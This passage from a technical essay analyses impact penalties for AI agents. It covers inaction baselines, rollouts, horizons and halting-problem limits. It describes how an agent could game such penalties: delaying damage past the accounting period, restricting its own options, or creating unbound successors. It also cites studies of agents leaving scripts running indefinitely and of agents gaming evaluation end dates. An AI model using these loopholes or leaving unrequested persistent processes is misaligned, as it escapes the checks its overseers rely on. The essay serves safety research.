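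With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a block of 31 turns, this comes to $0.45p$ instead of $0.50p$, so the robot gains by giving up moves it would not have made anyway. Armstrong presents this reduction as general for blocks of more than 30 turns, but it disappears when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At 0.996, the penalty is $0.100p$ for the 31-turn block and only $0.031p$ for the ordinary walk. His argument still works with a block of 12 turns, which is long enough for the walk and has a lower penalty than the ordinary walk at both discount factors, though at 0.996 the reduction is only about 2%.

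If a rollout lasts longer than the block, the reduction in the penalty disappears, because both simulations end with the robot free to go south. A permanent restriction is still in place at the end of any rollout. At $\gamma=0.9$ the penalty for it is $0.48p$, still less than $0.50p$.

In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong argues that the problem arises because these penalties depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, not because the baseline is reset at every step. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world would act like an ordinary reward, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting itself. He admits that one can also describe the restriction as a change in the world's state, which makes the agent formally consistent without changing its behaviour.

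One reader doubted that a free action outside the model of the environment made sense, and pointed out that whether the trick works depends on who computes the penalty. If an outside system computes it using the robot's full set of actions, the restriction does not lower the penalty. If that system accounts for restrictions, the agent might promise never to take any action with more than the minimum penalty, and a system that accepted this promise would stop counting the other actions. A commenter on the first post thought the behaviour could sometimes be welcome, since an agent might gain a narrow ability that it needs for its task instead of general power.

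### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial inaction baseline as a reliable way to avoid delayed side effects, but their experiments contain no such effects. In the Vase world used here, a vase stands on the shortest path and breaks when the agent walks into it. In Box and Soko-coin, boxes stand between the agent and its goal or the coins it must collect, and a box pushed the wrong way gets stuck immediately. Only Sushi has a delayed event, the customer's meal, and the agent should not interfere with it.

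The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode. "Exact" agents store every value separately, and "network" agents estimate the values with a small neural network. The reversibility reward gives agents credit for being able to return to the starting state.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
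| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

These results are good evidence that a baseline reduces interference, but they don't show whether the stepwise or the initial baseline is better, because every agent with a baseline used the initial one. The argument against the stepwise baseline relies on the door example, which the researchers worked out on paper. It is strong because it follows from the definitions, but it doesn't show how often a learning agent would find the better route, or how the initial baseline would perform over longer episodes.

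No later experiment seems to have compared the two baselines in a world with a delayed loss that the agent could still prevent. The closest work is by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, who penalize changes in the distance between the agent's world and a baseline world. If $d_t$ is that distance at step $t$, the penalty for the next move is $\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t$. When the distance starts at zero, the discounted penalties over $T$ steps add up to

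$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t)=\gamma^T d_T$$

Everything except the final distance cancels. If an open door counts as a distance of 0.1, the agent is penalized for opening it and, apart from discounting, regains the same amount when it closes it. With the stepwise penalty, the agent regains nothing by closing the door. Griffin and colleagues report that their agents avoided side effects in several gridworlds while still completing their tasks. With the initial inaction baseline, however, the agent would also be rewarded for putting the rescued vase back on its belt. If the distance depends only on what has already changed, damage that occurs after the last step adds nothing to the penalty.

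## Can an agent leave behind a process or another agent that acts later?

In the examples so far, the environment caused the delay, because the belt was long or the wind rose late. But an agent can also cause a delay itself. If the penalty covers only what happens before a certain step, the agent gains by making its damage happen after that step. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner listed this among several ways an agent could game his own penalty. He called it impact shunting, which means using some mechanism to delay an impact until the accounting period has ended.

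### Why an end date rewards delay

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for moving a vase from a table to either a belt or a shelf. The accounting period ends at step 20, and every inaction rollout runs until then. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.996 and $\lambda$ is 0.67. A vase on the belt falls off and breaks after five steps. If the robot first spends three steps slowing the belt, the vase takes 25 steps to fall. The shelf is safe but takes ten steps to reach. When the rollout includes the fall, putting the vase on the belt incurs a scaled penalty of 1, which lowers the robot's reward by 0.67.

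| Route | No penalty | Penalty ending at step 20 | Penalty with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the belt at once | 1 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Slow the belt, then use it | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.326 |
| Carry the vase to the shelf | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Wait until step 16, then use the belt | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.310 |

Without a penalty, the robot has no reason to slow the belt. If the penalty includes every fall, however late, the robot uses the shelf. If the penalty only includes falls before an end date, the robot slows the belt, giving up 0.012 of reward to avoid a penalty of 0.67, and the vase breaks at step 28. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't change this choice, because neither the slowed belt nor the shelf incurs a penalty and the slowed belt is quicker. When the penalty calculation restarts after step 20, the vase is already headed for a fall, so its loss is part of the new baseline.

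How long the damage must be delayed to escape the penalty depends on whether the agent could still prevent it at step 20. The comparison at that step uses attainable utility, which Turner computes over a fixed number of further steps, the attainable horizon. The robot could still take the vase off the slowed belt at step 20, so the fall escapes the penalty if it comes after the accounting period. If nobody could stop the fall, it would already lower attainable utility at step 20, and so be penalized, unless it also came after the attainable horizon.

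The robot can also postpone the action itself, as it does when it waits until step 16. Turner listed this as an open flaw, because rollouts get shorter towards the end of the period and late actions therefore incur less long-term penalty. He suggested that designers could commit to shutting down any agent that stays idle for a long time and then resumes. That might deter waiting, but it wouldn't apply to a robot that slows the belt, since that robot is never idle. He also considered a window that moves forward with the agent, but thought it would make the agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning it would later judge its own plan differently.

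Evaluations of present-day agents have end dates too. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had language models do the buying for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days and graded them once, on the change in the value of the business. Customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and some of that loss falls after day 90. The grader therefore deducts a reserve for 28 further days of reduced orders. It also writes down stock that will spoil before anyone buys it. The researchers included both deductions to stop the models from gaming the end of the quarter. The reserve removes much of the reason to postpone losses by a few weeks, but it doesn't cover losses after those 28 days.

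### Intent verification

Turner's answer to impact shunting was a test he called intent verification. An agent working towards a goal should take only actions that bring the goal closer than doing nothing would. Every action other than the no-op must therefore satisfy

$$Q_R(s,a)>Q_R(s,\varnothing)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, without the penalty. An action that fails incurs a penalty large enough to rule it out. Turner expected that, if actions were small enough, every way of gaming the penalty would include at least one that did nothing for the task.

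After spending one step slowing the belt, the robot can move the vase on the next step, just as it could after waiting. Slowing the belt and waiting both have a Q-value of 0.996, so slowing the belt fails the test.

Using the shelf also fails the test. The belt is the quickest way to finish the task, so a step towards the shelf leaves the robot no closer to finishing than standing still would. For the same reason, the test would forbid a robot crossing a room from stepping around a vase in its path. Turner conceded that the test might be too strict, but preferred that to one that was too lax. In this example the test is also too lax, because it exempts the no-op. The robot's best remaining choice is to wait until step 16 and then put the vase on the belt, which breaks the vase.

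A different problem arises when the robot chooses between whole routines, such as "slow the belt and put the vase on it". If the robot does nothing for twelve steps, the most it can still collect is 0.953. This routine is worth 0.988, so it passes the test. The routine completes the task and also starts the process that breaks the vase at step 28, but the test can't separate these effects because it assigns one value to the whole routine.

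Turner anticipated actions of this size, such as "go to the store and buy food". He suggested allowing only the actions that an agent without a penalty would choose, or perhaps those that come close, until the plan becomes too impactful. In the vase example, the strict version allows only the unmodified belt, so the robot breaks the vase for a net 0.33 or, at a higher $\lambda$, does nothing. A looser version that allows the shelf, at 0.961, must also allow the slowed belt, at 0.988, because the shelf, the safe route, is slower. Careful ways of doing a task are often slower, so other tasks probably have this problem too.

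### Why the penalty does not bind a successor

An agent could also leave behind another agent. Turner thought his measure, AUP, covered this. He wrote that since AUP does not depend on who is to blame for an impact, creating a high-impact successor is basically as impactful as being that successor.

Armstrong disputed this in a series of posts in 2020, collected in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP adds up what the first agent could achieve for each auxiliary reward. Turner is right if the first agent can give its successor orders, because the successor's abilities are then in effect its own and raise the penalty. But if the successor does not take orders, the formula doesn't count what it could do. The first agent therefore has to give up some control to avoid the penalty.

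The designer might try to add the successor's abilities to the sum. Armstrong replies that a successor need not be intelligent, or even an agent. He compares it to a boulder rolling past a button. Physics determines the boulder's path and a program determines the successor's actions, so it is unclear what either "could" have done instead. He doubts that anyone can define in general which objects count as successors. He treats successors as a special case of self-restriction, which the robot used when it blocked its own moves towards the red button.

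With the stepwise baseline, the first agent can avoid any further penalty by doing nothing once the successor exists, so the only penalty it would face is the one for creating the successor. A one-step comparison may set that penalty to zero, because a successor that has not yet acted may not have changed the first agent's options.

Inaction rollouts partly fix this. If the successor breaks a vase while the first agent waits in the simulation, the vase can't be repaired later, so creating the successor incurs a penalty. But the value at the end of each simulated wait still assumes that the first agent then pursues the auxiliary reward, which it never actually does. A successor might avoid interfering with a first agent that pursued the auxiliary reward, but act without that restraint otherwise. The penalty would reflect only how the successor behaves when the first agent pursues the auxiliary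 reward.

This argument assumes that the successor knows which policy the first agent is following, as Armstrong states in *(In)action rollouts*. If the successor knows this at once, it can treat the real and hypothetical cases differently from the start, but if it finds out only when the wait ends, it has to keep its options open for every auxiliary reward until then, which restrains it considerably. In the comments on his summary post, Armstrong suggested that the first agent, which is cooperating with its successor, could let the successor read its mind. One commenter objected that the usual formalism cannot describe mind-reading, because it keeps the agent separate from its environment. Armstrong replied that the successor doesn't need to know anything, as long as its program makes its behaviour depend on how the first agent moves.

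He did accept a correction from the same commenter. If the rollout simulates inaction and the first agent really is inactive, the successor can't tell the simulation from reality during the wait, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other. It therefore never becomes completely free. From the moment the successor is created, the penalty works roughly like one with the initial inaction baseline.

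Armstrong's results for that baseline depend on what the penalty measures:

| The penalty measures | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Successor escapes | Successor is bound |
| Abilities the first agent loses, as in relative reachability | Successor escapes | Successor is bound |
| Abilities the first agent gains, as in part of AUP | Successor escapes | Successor mostly escapes |

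A successor therefore adds little to the problems that rollouts already have with lost options, such as a broken vase. Power is the greater difficulty. AUP discourages the first agent from becoming *able* to achieve the auxiliary goals, but its successor only has to avoid changing how far those goals are actually achieved, so it can still acquire abilities that the penalty would have kept the first agent from acquiring.

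### Is creating the successor cheap enough?

Replying under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one of Armstrong's earlier posts, Krakovna saw little point in studying the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it misses delayed effects even when no successor is involved. She argued that with rollouts, the agent in Armstrong's example avoids a penalty for creating the successor because the auxiliary function gives a reward only when the first agent presses the red button, and because the successor never goes to the button. If the function gave a reward whoever pressed the button, and the successor did press it, the agent would be penalized for creating the successor. She concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only for successors that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards.

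A designer could choose auxiliary functions that account for successors. Krakovna suggested one that rewards any state other than the one before the successor's creation. In her example, nothing changes if the agent only waits, but a working successor changes something. The designer needs to recognize only the original state, so they don't have to define what counts as a successor.

But AUP would give this change only a small penalty. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that has only waited is one move away from a different state, so its attainable utility is 249. If a successor is at work, the state is already different, so attainable utility is 250. After scaling, the penalty is about 0.004.

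Armstrong answered that a penalty for creating a successor is not enough unless it exceeds the penalties for the agent's other options. Creating a successor can't incur a smaller penalty than doing nothing forever, but designers want the agent to act, so they will set the penalty weight low enough to permit some useful actions. A successor can control the auxiliary values more finely than most ordinary actions do, and the first agent incurs no further penalty after creating it. Armstrong therefore thought it plausible that creating a successor would incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful alternative. Building a successor also uses resources, which could itself change attainable utility, and he acknowledged that the successor would have to compensate for this.

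Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave an example that supports Armstrong. On the winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize an agent for every turn of the wheel. An agent that creates a successor to drive is penalized for creating it but not for steering. She considered this a general flaw in inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

One reader, who saw the no-op term as the main source of the loophole, asked what would happen if the designer deleted it from the formula. He pointed out that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty does not distinguish between people and successors.

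These arguments are theoretical and concern agents that can design other agents and accurately predict their behavior. They show that AUP's formula does not guarantee what Turner claimed about successors, but not that a trained agent would find the loophole.

### What software agents leave behind today

Current software agents do leave processes running. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted command lines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one case study, a researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file became stale. The agent started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted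 resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left its two scripts running. In another test, two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers designed these requests to produce loops, and in a milder test the agent checked its files for about three minutes and stopped. The study therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often. Stopping an agent's work can also be unreliable. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents and found that a task reported as stopped could still be running.

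Latent faults in code are better documented. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which a developer's change passed its tests but introduced a defect that a later change repaired. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days. They gave eleven models the original task and ran the tests for both changes on the result. On average, the models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but did so without the later defect in only 14.8%. Every case was one in which a human developer had already made a mistake, so the figures don't measure the defect rate in ordinary work.

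The models don't seem to have been postponing the damage on purpose. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to them, the average success rate rose to 91.2%, which suggests that the models had not recognized the problem. In the wholesale simulation, recognizing the problem was often not enough. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. The models connected the falling orders with their own short deliveries in 69 of those quarters, and they also protected all customers within three days of writing this down in only 12 of the 69.

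Attainable utility assumes that the agent would repair a pending fault if it pursued the relevant goal. Three studies of coding agents measured what happens when the faulty work is passed on:

- Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents received no test results from the graders. They ever repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.
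- Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran the same task from an agent's own earlier code and from the human developers' code. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks from their own code. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task.
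- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, started five agents from 198 states that other agents had declared finished but that failed hidden tests. Some included programs that were still running. On the larger set of tasks, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points compared with a clean start. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning.

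The agents in the last study passed most of those failing tests when they started from scratch, but they usually accepted what they had inherited. A measure that counted repairs the agents could make as if they had made them would have greatly underestimated the damage.

Graders can miss such effects by scoring too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed sequences of actions in which a service applied a requested change after a short delay. In all 150 trials with delays of 25 to 250 milliseconds, the score taken when the agent stopped differed from the score taken after the change had gone through. When successive runs shared the service, the late change also altered the next run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run separate storage, or checking that the service had been reset, reduced the number of altered results to zero. The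 researchers chose the delays, so these counts demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

Some graders also check too little. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks confirm that the requested result exists but don't rule out other changes. An audit of tasks that asked only for information found unrequested changes in 9 of 465 cases for one type of agent and 2 of 466 for another. These rates are low, but the tasks ran on a single platform in a single session, where a change could not set off others later.

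At least one report describes what an agent left behind affecting later runs outside a constructed test. Casheekar and Tangirala cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which found during cyber-testing that an agent had left behind instructions and files. Later runs of the evaluation found and used them.

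## Can any finite horizon be long enough?

A process that an agent leaves running can cause damage seconds or years later, so a designer who relies on inaction rollouts has to decide how many steps to simulate. The designer can't choose a safe number without knowing something about the world. An exact model of a finite world is enough to find one, but that number may be too large to simulate.

### No horizon works in every world

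Suppose the designer fixes the rollout length at $H$ steps before knowing which of two worlds the agent will work in. In both, the agent can press a button that starts a belt with a vase on it, and it can take the vase off at any time. In one world, the belt carries the vase to a padded tray. In the other, the vase falls off and breaks at step $H+1$. Up to step $H$, the vase is whole in both worlds and the agent could still save it, so attainable utility is 250 whether or not the agent pressed the button, and the penalty for pressing it is 0. A rollout of $H+1$ steps would include this fall but miss one at step $H+2$, and the same argument works for every $H$.

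If nobody could save the vase, an accurate estimate of attainable utility would fall as soon as the belt started. But an accurate estimate requires knowing what happens after step $H$, and this designer doesn't know that.

The argument shows that no single finite horizon is long enough for every world, but a particular world may still have one that is. If every belt in a building drops its load within 50 steps, a horizon of 50 steps is enough there. But if the agent has a dial that can set the belt to any speed, however slow, it can choose a delay longer than $H$ after the designer has chosen $H$, so no fixed horizon is enough even in that building.

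When delaying the damage takes work, the horizon only has to cover delays that the agent would find worth the work. In the earlier example, a robot spent three steps slowing a belt to escape the penalty, while a safe shelf was ten steps away. Suppose each step of work adds seven steps to the vase's journey, which normally takes five. The robot would spend at most nine steps on the belt, because at ten the shelf is just as quick. The vase would therefore fall by step 77 at the latest, and a penalty covering the first 80 steps would lead the robot to use the shelf. To do this calculation, the designer has to know how much work the agent needs to cause a delay, and a more capable agent probably needs less.

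### A finite world without chance

Suppose instead that the designer has an exact model of a deterministic world with a finite number of states, $|S|$. The agent runs two simulations, one starting with the action and one with the no-op, and records the pair of states $(s^a_k, s^{\varnothing}_k)$ at every step. Only $|S|^2$ different pairs exist, so some pair must appear twice among the first $|S|^2+1$. After the first move, both simulations contain only no-ops, so each pair determines the next, and once a pair recurs, everything that followed it repeats. Any difference that ever appears between the two futures therefore appears within $|S|^2$ steps.

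The agent has to compare the pair at every step up to that limit, because a single comparison at the end could fall on a step when a recurring difference is absent.

For a permanent loss, such as a broken vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, $|S|$ steps are enough, because one simulation can't reach any new state after that. The square matters when both futures keep changing. In a world of 100 states, one simulation might go round a loop of 49 states and the other a loop of 51. Since 49 and 51 have no common factor, each pair of states comes up only once every 2,499 steps.

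The agent can stop as soon as a pair repeats, without counting the states in advance. This happens quickly in a world that soon comes to rest. But the worst case is very long, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, and 30 give about 1.1 billion. SafeLife, the environment built on Conway's Game of Life, has too many states for this limit to be useful in practice.

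A simple timer can produce such long delays. Suppose the agent starts a timer made of binary digits, or bits, that counts through all its settings and then tips a vase off a table. The agent could move the vase at any time before that, so its attainable utility stays at 250 until the timer finishes.

| Bits in the timer | Settings | Delay at one tick per second | Time to simulate at a million steps per second |
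|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 12 days | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 billion years | 585,000 years |

Anyone who can read the timer's display knows when it will run out without waiting. A long delay is therefore not always hard to predict, but it is for a method that can only move forward one step at a time.

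### Completeness thresholds

Engineers who check hardware and software designs have the same problem. In bounded model checking, a program searches every possible run of a system up to $k$ steps for one that violates a stated property. *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking* (Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues) points out that finding no violation is inconclusive, because one may occur after step $k$. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) defines a completeness threshold as a number of steps such that, if no run up to that length violates the property, no run of any length does. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes how such a threshold turns a bounded proof into an unbounded guarantee.

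For the property "a bad state never occurs", one completeness threshold is the system's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between any two reachable states. If the system can reach a bad state, it can do so within that many steps. For "a good state eventually occurs", the threshold is the recurrence diameter, the longest path that visits no state twice. A run that violates this property enters a loop without ever reaching a good state, so the search must be long enough to find the loop.

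A delayed side effect fits the first kind of property. We can treat each pair of simulated states as one state of a larger system, and call a pair bad if its two attainable utilities differ by more than some tolerance. The action is harmless if no bad pair ever occurs. An inaction rollout follows only one path, so the diameter and the recurrence diameter here both equal the number of steps before the pairs start to repeat. The $|S|^2$ limit is an upper bound on that number.

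Clarke and colleagues show that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the original problem of checking whether the property holds. The smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds, and the length of the shortest violation if it fails. Anyone who knew this number could therefore tell whether the property holds by checking at most the starting state.

Engineers therefore settle for an upper bound, but the usual bounds are also hard to compute. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for finding a circuit's diameter essentially have to compute every state the circuit can reach. One such bound, the recurrence diameter, can be far too large to help. If a person can put a panel of 30 switches into any setting in one move, the panel's diameter is 1, but its recurrence diameter is over a billion because a path can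 visit every setting once before it repeats. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even when every state is written out, and harder still when, as usual, the description lists only the variables and rules.

Many real systems have short thresholds. Clarke and colleagues cite an analysis of hardware in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. They name counters as the leading cause of exponentially long paths in circuits, and a timer is a counter. A chip designer can separately check the parts that have no counters, but an agent's designer has less control because the agent may be able to build a timer out of whatever it finds.

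### When the damage is a matter of chance

The $|S|^2$ limit fails if the world is random, because the same state can lead to different outcomes on different visits. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a loose shelf that has a one-in-a-million chance of giving way at each step. If we count only whether the vase is whole or broken, the world has two states, so the limit is four steps. The chance that the vase breaks within four steps is 0.0004%.

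The chance that the vase breaks within $H$ steps is $1-(1-10^{-6})^H$, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 steps, 63% for a million and 99% for 4.6 million. This approaches 1 as $H$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite rollout shows that the vase is certain to break eventually, even though it is.

With a comparison at step 1,000 and exact probabilities, the penalty is about 0.25 instead of 250. If the agent instead estimates the probabilities from 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps each, there is a 90% chance that the vase survives in all of them and the penalty is 0.

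A short horizon is still enough to find out whether the vase *can* break. If a finite world can reach a state by chance, it can do so without visiting any state twice, so within $|S|-1$ steps. An agent that examines every possible outcome, rather than sampling, will find the broken vase on the first step.

The long-run probability doesn't require a long simulation either if the agent knows the odds. Let $p$ be the chance that the shelf gives way at a given step and $x$ the chance that it ever does. Either it gives way now, or it holds and the situation is the same as before:

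$$x=p+(1-p)x$$

For any $p$ above zero, the only solution is $x=1$. An agent can solve equations like this for any finite world whose probabilities it knows, though the number of equations grows with the number of states.

### What discounting settles

A finite horizon is always long enough to compute a discounted penalty to any desired accuracy, whatever the world is like, provided the simulation is right. The rollout value adds up attainable utility over all later steps, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If the agent stops after $H$ terms and no value exceeds $V_{\max}$, the part it leaves out is at most

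$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_{\max}=\gamma^H V_{\max}$$

The penalty is the difference between two rollout values. The part omitted from each value lies between 0 and this bound, so the error in the difference can't exceed the bound either.

With $\gamma$ at 0.996, the largest value is 250. To keep the error below 0.01, the agent needs

$$H\ge\frac{\ln(250/0.01)}{-\ln 0.996}\approx 2{,}527$$

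This limits only the error in a penalty that has already discounted late losses, so it does not fully provide the guarantee that the other cases lack. A vase that breaks 2,527 steps into the rollout adds less than 0.01 to the penalty, so the agent can stop there, even though the vase is still worth 250 when it breaks. If each step takes a second, the agent can ignore everything that happens after 42 minutes.

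Raising $\gamma$ gives late losses more weight and also lengthens the required rollout. The figures below again assume an auxiliary reward of 1 per step and an error of at most 0.01.

| Discount factor | Largest value | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 267 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2,527 |
| 0.9993 | 1,429 | 16,951 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | about 18.4 million |

The same limitation appears in the loose shelf example even with an infinite horizon. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, the exact rollout value of the vase on the shelf is $1/(1-0.996(1-10^{-6}))$, or about 249.94. The penalty for putting it there is about 0.06, even though the vase is certain to break.

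### Worlds that can run any program

In some worlds, even a designer who knows every rule has no general way to compute a long enough horizon. Suppose the agent's action starts a program on a computer with unlimited memory, and a mechanism tips the vase off the table if the program ever finishes. The agent could move the vase at any time before then. An inaction rollout detects the loss only if it runs until the program finishes.

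Every program has a sufficient horizon, since it either halts at some step or never breaks the vase, but no single method can find that horizon for all programs. With such a method, we could find out whether any program ever halts by running it for the number of steps the method gave. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, a result called the undecidability of the halting problem.

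The Game of Life can run any program if its board is unlimited. Real computers have finite memory, so the $|S|^2$ limit technically applies to them. But one gigabyte of memory has about 8 billion bits, so the number of possible states has more than two billion digits.

The programs don't have to be complicated. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that moves along a tape of 0s and 1s, following a rule at each step that depends on its internal state and the symbol it reads. The busy beaver value $S(n)$ is the most steps a machine with $n$ internal states can take before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s, so it is the shortest horizon long enough for every machine of that size.

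The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. A computer that simulates a million steps per second can run that many in about 47 seconds, but proving that a longer horizon is never needed was much harder. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs longest before halting in 1989. An online collaboration called bbchallenge completed the proof in 2024, after determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and checking the argument with the proof assistant Coq.

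One five-state machine, Skelet #1, starts looping only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps, so waiting for a machine to repeat itself wouldn't have worked. The researchers instead reasoned about the behaviour of such machines to prove that they never halt. In nearly all cases they did not need a separate proof for each machine, because a program could find an invariant set, a set of configurations that the machine never leaves and that includes no halting configuration.

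Nobody knows the value for six states. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page that tracks the search, gives a lower bound from June 2025. The value of a tower of exponents containing eight 10s is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. The value of the third tower is roughly the number of steps the record machine takes before it halts. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that writing such numbers out in standard notation is physically impossible.

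By 30 October 2026 the collaboration had reduced the undecided six-state machines to 608, counting equivalent machines once. It had simulated each one for at least $10^{13}$ steps, which would take more than 300,000 years at one step per second, and none had halted. For most of the machines that the page lists as mathematically hard, probabilistic arguments strongly suggest whether they will halt. One exception has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting.

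bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research summary, reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove it. If those axioms could establish the value of $S(372)$, they could also prove that this machine never halts, by showing that it is still running after that many steps. So they can't establish a horizon long enough for every machine of that size.

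Individual cases may still be solvable. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady wrongly predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth value. A proof can also settle a question that no amount of simulation could. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that the machine never halts.

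### Nayebi's results on corrigible agents

Nayebi, whose adaptation of AUP came up earlier, applies the halting problem to agents. He calls an agent corrigible if, among other things, it accepts shutdown, doesn't interfere with its off-switch and creates only agents that do the same. He asks whether a checker could determine, for any agent and environment, if the agent has any chance of ever violating these conditions.

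He proves that no checker can do this by constructing, for any program, an agent that simulates the program, does nothing else while it runs, and commits a violation if the program halts. A checker that judged every such agent correctly would solve the halting problem. He extends the result to checkers that can consult transcripts of proposed oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

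The result concerns arbitrary agents, and Nayebi applies it to agents that an attacker has modified. It doesn't show that a particular agent or a restricted class of agents is impossible to verify. If an agent is going to commit a violation, a long enough simulation can confirm it, but no length of simulation can confirm in general that an agent never will.

In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi lists three ways forward: restrict agents to a class that a checker can decide, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He chooses the last two and limits the check to a horizon $H$. The checker may choose $H$, but $H$ can grow only polynomially with the length of the description of the agent and its environment. He states that a randomized algorithm can then decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly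 zero.

The proof supports a weaker claim. The algorithm simulates many runs, scores each one 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if not, and adds noise to protect privacy. It declares the agent safe if the average is below a quarter. An agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs will therefore usually pass, although the definition requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

A lower cut-off wouldn't fix this. Some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as making 100 yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of logical conditions. An agent could make the choices by flipping coins and commit a violation only if they satisfy every condition. The probability of a violation would then be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for zero probability would therefore give a fast way to tell whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution,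 and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Such a test can quickly separate agents that never commit a violation from agents that often do. Smaller risks take more runs to rule out. The checker needs about three million runs without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per run.

The result also doesn't help a designer choose $H$. Adding one bit to a timer doubles its delay but only slightly lengthens its description. A horizon that grows polynomially with description length therefore becomes too short as timers get longer. For example, if an agent and its timer take 1,000 bits to describe, a horizon of $1{,}000^2$ covers a million steps, but a 30-bit timer runs for more than a billion.

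Nayebi's own multi-step guarantee also weakens quickly over longer horizons. It bounds the probability that his agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during $T$ rounds. The bound contains the factor

$$1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots+\gamma^{-(T-1)}$$

which grows exponentially with $T$. The proof also requires $\gamma$ to be below a third, or lower still in some cases, unless the designer clips the rewards. At $\gamma=0.3$ the bound for ten rounds is about 73,000 times as large as for one round. This is an upper limit and not a prediction, but the errors in the learned reward and in planning would have to be tiny for it to mean anything.

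### When damage follows within a known time

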